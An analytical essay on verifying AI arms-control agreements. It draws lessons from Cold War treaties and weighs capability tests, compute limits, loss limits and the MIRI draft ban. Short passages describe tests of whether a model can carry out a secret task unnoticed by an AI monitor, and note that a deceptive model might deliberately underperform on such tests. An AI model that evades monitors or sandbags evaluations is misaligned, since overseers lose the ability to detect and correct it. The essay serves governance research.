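The 1979 Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms, SALT II, allowed each party to encrypt telemetry except where doing so impeded verification of the treaty. But an outsider can't know whether an encrypted signal contains something relevant. An American participant interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* called the arrangement a "Catch 22" because the Soviets agreed not to encrypt what the treaty covered, then kept the treaty from covering the things Americans wanted.

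The US Senate never voted on SALT II, and the two governments only said they would respect it. *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a newspaper article from the 1980s, reports that the Soviets sharply increased encryption around 1981. The American negotiator Ralph Earle told the paper that, in his "subjective view", they did so when Washington made clear it would not ratify the treaty. The Soviets maintained that they were within the rules. President Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986 and cited encrypted telemetry as one reason, along with a new missile and an excess of launchers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

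If Earle was right, the Soviets tolerated observation as part of a bargain about limits, and tolerated less of it as the bargain collapsed. That is evidence against asking for openness without also agreeing on limits. The next major treaty, START I of 1991, dropped the test of relevance, banning nearly all encryption of telemetry and requiring the parties to exchange recordings.

The other major compliance dispute of the 1980s began in 1983, when an American satellite photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, because one deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defense. This one was about 750 kilometers from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 they admitted that it violated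 the treaty, and they later tore it down.

Satellites made it harder for states to hide violations of arms agreements. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, an American senator quoted Winston Churchill's complaint that Germany had secretly turned permitted 10,000-ton ships into 26,000-ton ones before the Second World War, and that the British Admiralty had been unable to find out. By 1983, the Soviet Union could not finish building a radar unnoticed, though it could still dispute the radar's purpose for six years.

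### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the missile agreements, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, notes that the convention has no formal inspection process. Members rely on consultation and on what other members choose to tell them.

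The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, many of them at institutes that also did civilian research on vaccines and other medicines. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. By then the convention had been in force for 14 years. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

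This case weakens the argument for an early promise more than any of the missile disputes does. The ban came before scientists could engineer microbes genetically, and after the United States had given up its own biological weapons. A promise should have been easy to keep under roughly those conditions, but the Soviets seem to have treated other countries' restraint as an opportunity.

The convention banned weapons but not secrecy. If every member had also promised to declare its large laboratories, an undeclared one would have been incriminating in itself. But many of the Soviet institutes were publicly known, and the Soviets hid what some of their staff were doing inside. A complete list of buildings would have told foreign governments where to look, but they would still have needed access to inspect them.

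### Iraq and the limits of a declaration

As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had declared nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited regularly and found the material in order. Their job was essentially to check that declared material stayed where it should be, and they had little practical ability to search for anything Iraq had left out.

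After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large program to enrich uranium for bombs. Part of it had been running at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors had visited for years. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The equipment used an electromagnetic method that the American bomb program had used in the 1940s. Iraq had kept the project hidden even though the United States had long since described the method in public, and most experts considered it obsolete.

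The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. States that adopt it must describe their nuclear research, uranium mines and manufacture of key equipment, as well as their nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium. The agency could now look for things a state had left out of its declaration, as well as check what it had included. Governments that sold nuclear technology tightened their export controls at the same time.

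In this case, the openness rules came 27 years after the treaty and its limits took effect in 1970. This is evidence that states can strengthen verification later, but they did so only after a war had exposed the gap, and the new rules applied only to states that accepted them. Iran hadn't accepted them when it began a secret nuclear program in the late 1990s. Wasil and colleagues credit an exiled opposition group with exposing that program in 2002.

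### South Africa's missing years

South Africa's case comes closest to testing whether inspectors can reconstruct a baseline. The country built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. President F. W. de Klerk first publicly disclosed the bombs in March 1993, in a speech to parliament.

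The inspectors had to establish that no bomb material was missing from the inventory. Physics helped them, because enrichment doesn't destroy uranium. A plant separates natural uranium into an enriched product and depleted waste, and together these contain all the uranium that went in:

feed = product × (product grade − waste grade) ÷ (natural grade − waste grade)

Uranium is graded by its share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Natural uranium contains 0.711%. To make one kilogram at 90% and leave 0.3% in the waste, a plant must take in about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and discard 217. Making 55 kilograms of this material for a simple bomb would leave almost 12 tonnes of waste, which would be hard to explain.

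South Africa opened its sites and gave IAEA inspectors years of daily operating records from its enrichment plant. The inspectors measured the stocks, interviewed staff and examined two shafts in the Kalahari desert that the government had drilled for nuclear tests. At first the uranium-235 accounts did not quite balance. After working through the records, the IAEA judged that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration, and it found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

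South Africa shows that inspectors can establish a baseline late, but the conditions there were unusually good. The country had one small program, which it had already ended, and its government wanted the world to believe that. Even so, it had destroyed many of its weapons documents before the inspectors could see them, and the inspectors could say only that they had found nothing wrong. A state still racing its rivals is unlikely to cooperate as much.

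### Did openness have to come first?

In most of these cases, a limit on a weapon was worth little until someone could observe the weapon. Early on, governments mostly did this without permission, using spy planes and satellites. A supporter of an early promise can fairly argue that AI has no equivalent of those satellites, because a picture of a data center reveals so little, and that states will therefore have to agree to be observed. On that reading, 1972 is a poor precedent because governments had already solved the hard problem of observing each other's weapons.

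These cases can't settle whether a promise not to run secret AI projects would succeed. Negotiators chose limits that they could check, so it's no surprise that the checkable limits look successful. Nobody knows whether a full test ban would have followed in 1963 if the Soviets had said yes in 1955. The one clear attempt to get openness on its own failed in an afternoon, and the concealment clauses that did restrain someone were part of a larger deal. If anything, the precedents favor pairing such a promise with a limit or benefit that the other side wants.

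### How AI differs from missiles and uranium

Daley places AI somewhere between missile silos and fermenters, a comparison taken from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Satellites can recognize a missile silo, which has only one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large training cluster is a fixed installation like a silo, but it has many legitimate uses, as a fermenter does. The Soviet biological institutes are a more worrying precedent for these clusters than the silos are.

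Missiles and nuclear bombs also have to be tested outside the laboratory, where other countries can detect the tests. A missile transmits telemetry in flight, and a nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments abroad can record. Developers can test an AI model in the building where they trained it, without producing any signal that a foreign listening post could pick up.

AI has no good counterpart to uranium bookkeeping either. Inspectors could compare a data center's chips with the computation its owner reported, but a finished model leaves no physical waste to measure, whereas enriching uranium does. A government also can't account for every copy of a model it has deleted the way South Africa could account for its bomb material.

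AI training is also faster than weapons construction was. An American intelligence official told the U.S. Senate in 1979 that the missile defenses around Moscow had taken between seven and nine years to build. The dispute over the unfamiliar silos could last until 1977 without much harm because the silos stayed in place. Developers can complete a frontier training run in weeks or months, so a commission required to meet only twice a year, as the SALT commission was, might not discuss it until the model was in use.

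Another difference is that governments owned the missiles and could open a base to inspectors if they chose, while private companies own most frontier AI and keep trade secrets in the buildings that inspectors would want to enter. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States has already rejected a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information.

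The hardest difference to negotiate around may be what a government could gain from concealment. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that neither could escape destruction. A few hidden missiles would not have changed that. If a government believes that a hidden AI project could give it a lasting monopoly, the old treaties offer little guidance on how to make that government stop.

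## Deciding which capabilities to name and how to measure them

In 1972 negotiators limited missile launchers partly because satellites could count them. Negotiators on AI would have to turn a worry about dangerous systems into something that rival governments could both check. "A model that can carry out cyberattacks" is too vague, because almost any chatbot can help with some attack and no system can break into everything. A usable definition has to specify the task, the amount of human help allowed, the baseline for comparison and the required success rate.

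The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, made a start in March 2024 with five proposed "red lines". Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, list them. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence
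- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The list suggests that experts from rival countries can agree on what to worry about. Its wording is still far from precise enough for a treaty, since two governments could argue for years about what "unduly" and "substantially" mean.

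### Four capabilities and their tests

For cyberattack, the line could be the ability to break into a network with specified defenses and reach a specified target without human help. Evaluators can test this on a cyber range, which is a simulated network. The model either reaches the target or it doesn't, so this is probably the easiest of the four capabilities to measure. The parties would still have to agree on how good the defenses are, whether anyone is defending the network during the test, and how much the model may spend on computing.

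They would also need to choose a success rate, and a low one can be misleading. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Proving that the rate is low also takes many runs. A model with a 10% success rate would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, so 30 straight failures don't quite rule out that rate.

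A model's ability to help someone make biological weapons is harder to test, because the most informative experiment would be unethical. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment proposes a "tripwire", a capability that triggers extra precautions. A model would reach this one if its advice gave a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The ideal test would give capable people without relevant expertise basic equipment and the model, and see whether they succeeded more often than a control group without the model, but anyone who succeeded would have made a real weapon.

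Evaluators therefore use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes tests in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model. Researchers can also have a human expert advise novices over chat, playing the part of a future model, to see where good advice helps most. The cheapest test is a set of questions about biology and chemistry. Answering such questions is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score mainly means that evaluators need a harder test.

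The better tests need many participants. Suppose 10% of novices complete a simulated task without a model, and negotiators set the limit at 20% for novices who use one. By standard statistical methods, a trial would need roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Repeating this for every new model would be slow and expensive, and a smaller trial could easily miss a real doubling of the success rate.

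Automated AI research is the hardest of the four to define because AI can take over research gradually. The IDAIS line allows an AI system to improve itself if people approve and assist. A company whose models did nearly all its research might therefore comply as long as some people stayed involved. Negotiators could instead draw the line at a given share of research done by AI or a given increase in the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that share, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates compute.

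Some tests of this capability already exist. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. It isn't obvious what score would mean that a model could run the research by itself.

Outsiders can look for the speed-up itself if the company gives them access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their own work. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which had more than one plausible explanation. A foreign inspector would presumably see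 less than METR did.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no access at all. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. If inspectors treated each false alarm as a violation, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating in Gan's example would rise from 0.32 to 0.58. The method also depends on published test scores, so it can't detect progress in a model that a company keeps to itself.

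The line for evading human oversight could be the ability to carry out a forbidden task without a monitor noticing. Evaluators can give a model an ordinary task and a secret one, then count how often the monitor, usually another AI system, notices the secret one. A model that goes unnoticed has the capability, but getting caught is weaker evidence that a model lacks it, because a model that is good at deception might deliberately do badly on the test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more capable models to become more aware of being tested and the main current methods of auditing them to work less well.

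One way around this problem is to make the developer prove that a model is safe, as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes for models above certain capability levels. The developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Nobody would then have to demonstrate that the model can deceive its overseers. But someone would have to judge the argument, and a rival government might not trust a judge in the developer's country.

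### Tests that understate what a model can do

A test shows what a model did with particular instructions and tools. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the same model might do much better with different prompts, more training or extra software. Tests also overstate a model's ability when it has memorized the answers to similar questions. Underestimates are more worrying in an arms agreement, because a government that wants its model to pass can simply put little effort into testing it. The agreement would therefore need to require a minimum effort, such as a set budget, skilled testers and permission for them to retrain the model.

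IDAIS and the Carnegie primer both recommend acting before a model reaches the line, at what IDAIS calls an early-warning threshold. The gap between the threshold and the line should depend on how quickly models improve and how long testing takes. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the most capable models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If testing and a decision took three months, the threshold would need to be about 0.14 units below the line. That allows only for the delay, so negotiators would want a wider gap to account for poor testing and for improvements after the test.

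Even a perfect capability test works only after somebody has trained the model. By then the weights exist, and a thief could copy them or the owner could hide them. This is the strongest reason for an agreement to use something besides capability.

### Banning conduct

A ban on conduct forbids an act, such as an AI system copying itself without permission, whatever the model's size or test scores, so nobody has to predict what a model can do. The public can easily understand such a rule, and a government would find it embarrassing to oppose.

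The rule also works mostly after harm has occurred. The victim of a cyberattack may notice the damage without knowing whose model caused it, and if a model successfully deceives its overseers, there may be no incident to report. Many people would reasonably object to waiting for the first AI-assisted biological attack before finding a violation.

The IDAIS list's line on power covers what a system does, while its line on cyberattacks covers what a system is able to do. A model that could shut down a bank but never had would break only the line on cyberattacks. Negotiators would have to say which kind of rule they meant, because a rule about actions needs a way to investigate incidents and a rule about abilities needs a test. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, a rule about abilities seems better, since a single use could be catastrophic.

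### What experts preferred in 2024

The most systematic evidence on these choices comes from Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford. In September and October 2024, they asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds for advanced AI, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. About 70% of the invitations went to members of the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest to other AI researchers.

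| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Weaknesses in current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a system's risks are unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| Red lines should help decide whether to pause development | 0.93 |
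| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| There should be training compute thresholds | 0.28 |

The experts most wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, yet they preferred to base them on capability, which is hard to verify, rather than compute, which is easier. Of all the statements, they disagreed most about the one on whether to have compute thresholds. On average, people in the private sector slightly opposed using compute to pick out systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the other experts favored it (0.79). This may be partly because companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, but they may also know more about how poorly compute predicts danger.

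The survey offers limited guidance for a treaty. Its statements were mostly about what companies and regulators should do, and it included no direct question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool. More than 60% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Still, its results support the sensible approach of using compute to choose which models to test, then deciding what happens to those models based on the tests.

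### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses compute more aggressively than that. Scher and colleagues would let anyone do a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be banned. Post-training would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The body running the agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

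Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities than compute, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous either. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high could lead to human extinction. The ban begins slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted to leave some room for algorithms to improve.

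The lower limit of 10^22 FLOP is based on what someone with only a few chips could do. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform that many operations, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. The same chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless.

The limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. An agreement couldn't realistically stop people from running these models, but it could stop large projects to improve them. Negotiators would need a rule for adding up separate runs, since ten runs of 5 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model total 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

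Countries have agreed before to limits below what they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. For AI, though, the gap has become very wide. Our World in Data's highest estimate of the compute used to train any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is 940 times the draft's limit. The draft would therefore forbid companies to train anything close to their current models again, although they could keep using existing ones. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is remote will find this restriction absurd.

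The limit also doesn't count compute that a developer spent on other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model can be far more capable than others trained with the same compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates of efficiency for this reason. The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to the training data for runs above 10^22, which should help them detect distillation, but they wouldn't have this access for smaller runs.

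### How a compute limit ages

Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit on compute permits more capable models each year. If efficiency improves by a factor g every year, a result that takes F operations today will take

F ÷ g^t

after t years. It will fall below a limit L after

t = ln(F ÷ L) ÷ ln(g)

Ho and colleagues put g at about 6. They assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

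capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k describes how much extra compute helps, and b describes the quality of the algorithms and data. A comparison of different-sized models that Meta had trained by the same recipe gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the most capable models, b was rising by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold.

Take a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today. With a sixfold improvement each year, it will need about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years and will fall below the MIRI draft's limit after about 2.6 years. Other rates give very different answers:

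| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after two years | Years until the result needs less than 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 |
| 9-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | 4.0 × 10^22 | 1.2 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, while Scher and Thiergart use three. Ho and colleagues get nine when they look only at the models with the best algorithms for their time. The full range for their main estimate runs from no improvement to 50-fold, mostly because the three families of Meta models gave different values of k. They also had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which may be wrong.

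An average rate can hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such invention could undo a limit with little warning, which is one reason their draft would also restrict research on algorithms. If those restrictions reduced the yearly improvement to 1.5-fold, the result in the example would take more than 11 years to fall below 10^24. The compute limit depends heavily on these research restrictions, which are much harder to check than the number of chips.

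Progress may also have sped up since these estimates. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. The models' error had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Both larger training runs and better algorithms reduce this error, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. Still, it is risky to plan around a rate estimated in 2025.

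### Anthropic's figures for 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

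Given the disclosure, a limit of 10^26 would miss many of these models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported a California law on AI safety. Since June it has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. At a sixfold yearly improvement, lowering a limit tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

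The news matters less for the MIRI draft, since 10^26 FLOP is still a hundred times its limit. But it should worry anyone trying to find secret projects, because the 19,800 chips in the earlier example needed 740 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP and could finish one of 10^26 FLOP in 74 days.

In the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones could have used more compute, and that what matters is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities. Nesov is right about the wording, and Anthropic gave no figures for individual models. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in the research group Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those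 are the newest leading models. Negotiators would therefore be choosing a compute limit with poor information about which models it would cover.

### Limiting prediction error instead

OpenAI has suggested a measure that would stay useful for longer than compute. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its average error is called the loss, or log-perplexity. Both more compute and better algorithms lower the loss, so a limit on it would not become looser simply because algorithms improved. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on this and other measurements, and not cross them until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure, but does not know what they will be.

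Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's figures. But Kaplan pointed out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards correct answers. A developer could stay within the limit and still make a model considerably more dangerous.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 910. One splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.70. The other uses 1,820 tokens, so its loss is 0.50, and only this model appears to have crossed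 a threshold set between the two values. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The parties would still need a shared sample of text that no developer had trained on, and a way to confirm that the reported loss came from the real model.

### Who could revise the limits

Any of these limits would need regular revision. With a sixfold yearly improvement, a compute limit reviewed once a year would be six times too loose by the next review, and one reviewed every three months would be about 1.6 times too loose. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof", defined as frequently updated (average score 1.47). They opposed letting companies alone set them (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They preferred panels that also included academics, civil society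 and the people affected.

Scher and colleagues would let a technical body and the two main powers change the limits. The body's Director-General could change a FLOP limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The draft would also have the technical body evaluate models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would give it some evidence for these decisions. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP were much better than one trained with the same amount a year earlier, that would be a good reason to lower the limit.

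The veto protects both governments from a limit they can't accept, but it also tends to keep the existing limit in place. If either government refused to tighten it, the limit would stay the same while algorithms improved, and a government with better algorithms would have a reason to refuse. The parties could agree in advance to lower the limit by a set factor each year unless both voted to stop. But they would have to choose the factor, and the best available estimates run from 1 to 50. They also couldn't keep lowering the limit for long. At a sixfold rate, keeping up with algorithms would bring the ban from 10^24 down to 10^22 in about 2.6 years, and inspectors would then have to worry about what someone could do in a week with 16 chips.

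## Choosing the kind of agreement

A treaty that takes years to negotiate would be poorly suited to a limit that needs tightening every few months. Governments can choose looser agreements that are quicker to reach, but these don't give anyone the right to enter a data center. The best choice depends on what the parties ask of one another, and so far the United States and China have asked for very little.

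### Five forms

| Form | Speed | Binding force | Revision | Use for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Usually years | Binds states under international law | Slow, unless a technical body may change the details | Can oblige parties to admit inspectors |
| Political declaration | Weeks or months | Political only | The signers issue another one | Little, though it can start an exchange of information |
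| Matching unilateral statements | Days, if both governments are willing | Each government's own word | Either can change its mind alone | Only what others can see from outside |
| Technical understanding between agencies | Months | Usually none in law | Officials can do it themselves | Good for settling test methods, report formats and contacts |
| Company commitments | Weeks or months | Reputation, unless a law or contract backs them | Each company decides | Whatever the companies publish |

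How long a treaty takes to negotiate depends mostly on what is in it. In 1963 the negotiators in Moscow finished the partial test ban in under two weeks, once they had left out underground tests. A treaty that only required notice of accidents might go quickly too. Approval at home is a separate obstacle. Two-thirds of the US Senate must consent to a treaty, and SALT II never reached a vote.

In the best-known case of matching statements, President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. The announcements covered thousands of weapons but included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its cuts. It helped that both governments had come to see many of these weapons as a liability, whereas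 neither Washington nor Beijing sees frontier AI that way.

An understanding between agencies attracts less attention and may do more for monitoring. Two testing institutes can agree on what a report should contain, try that format, and change it the next month. The seismologists who designed the monitoring system for the test ban worked somewhat like this. But officials can exchange only what their governments allow, so an understanding of this kind works best under a political agreement.

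Company commitments apply directly to the owners of the models. Before the September 2026 talks, American officials suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. The center considers this inadequate, and it would probably not satisfy Beijing either. In a post that many observers read as setting out conditions for the talks, China's state broadcaster said that Washington must first prove that any rules bind its own companies, and asked for third-party audits. The administration has an arrangement for vetting American frontier models, but it has not published the terms, so Beijing cannot check them. An Illinois law that requires independent audits from January 2028 would be better evidence that rules bind American companies.

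### From incident notice to a halt

| What the agreement asks for | What a party gives up | What others need to see | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | The option of keeping quiet after an accident | Very little | Agreed in September, with few details published |
| Advance declaration of large training runs | Surprise | Chip inventories, records of chip use, some access to sites | Proposed |
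| A cap on training or capability | Models above the line | The same, plus the size or results of each run | Proposed |
| A halt | Further progress at the frontier | The same, plus research and smaller groups of chips | Proposed |

An agreement to notify other governments of AI incidents is attractive because accidents can look like attacks. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University, warn that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate strike. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, the Chinese government would have wanted to hear within hours that nobody had ordered the break-in.

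Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, argues that such a system can work without trust, as long as both sides accept that they share a vulnerability. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes him as saying that agreed contacts and procedures would help the two governments establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. The Center for American Progress adds that the Communist Party probably fears a runaway model from a hurried American company more than one from its own laboratories, so Beijing should want to know what Washington is doing about the risk.

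Incident notice is less reliable for secret projects. If a model escapes from a covert project, its owner can't report the escape without revealing the project. A government would be most tempted to stay silent about the laboratories its rival knows least about.

### Declaring large training runs in advance

In August 2026, Daley examined a more demanding kind of notice. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. A run could be any size if it was declared and monitored, but an undeclared run above the threshold would breach the agreement.

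National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not alter without leaving evidence. A jointly run technical secretariat would receive narrow reports drawn from these records and compare them with chip inventories. It would ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. Daley includes only two countries for simplicity, and says a real system would also need help from other states that host the chips.

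This would partly commit the parties to not running secret projects, because a secret run above the size limit would violate it. It would not cover smaller runs or chips outside the agreement. The records would also have to arrive during the run to serve as a warning.

A government that would reject a cap might accept a promise not to run secret projects, because it could go on developing AI as fast as before. Daley names three conditions: both countries expect development to continue, neither expects a small, temporary lead to bring a long monopoly, and each would lose more by rushing to catch up after a surprise than it would gain by hiding its own projects.

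A rough calculation shows how these conditions fit together. Suppose a government gains S if it surprises its rival with a major advance and loses C if the rival surprises it. Let q be the chance that the next surprise is its own. Ignoring the cost of disclosure, it does better with mutual notice when

(1 − q) × C > q × S

which is the same as

q < C / (C + S)

If C is three times S, both governments gain from notice as long as neither has more than a 75% chance of being first. C can be larger than S because a surprised government may start a crash program or put its forces on alert, which harms it greatly without helping the other side. In a pure contest for dominance, one side's loss is the other's gain, so C equals S, the limit falls to 50%, and whichever government is more likely to be first refuses.

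Daley likewise concludes that a leader has no incentive to join if a large enough lead would be decisive and lasting. The leader would withhold the warning because it would help the laggard. How American officials see the race therefore matters more than the actual size of the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Someone who holds that view might still report accidents, since doing so does little to shrink the lead, but be reluctant to announce the next big training run.

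The idea could also fail because of domestic politics. Daley describes a loop in which officials who worry about spying restrict the data they hand over. The missing data leaves doubts about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more access, and that revives the worry about spying. Better analysis may not help, because a system that is better at spotting a hidden run is also better at extracting secrets from the records.

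### A halt: the design of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is the most demanding. Its ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is technically a cap, but the limit is so far below the compute used to train current models that it would halt frontier development. MIRI's *Summary* describes fifteen articles. The first forbids members from developing superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction work toward it.

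The United States and China would join the agreement first and other countries later. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Executive Council, which would appoint the Director-General and oversee the technical body. The technical body would evaluate models, track chips, control research and collect information from members, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

A developer planning a run large enough to need approval would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to consent, and the technical body could pause the run if it found something alarming. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, would have to move into a monitored facility. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close. The draft's restrictions on research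 would also cover work that makes monitoring harder.

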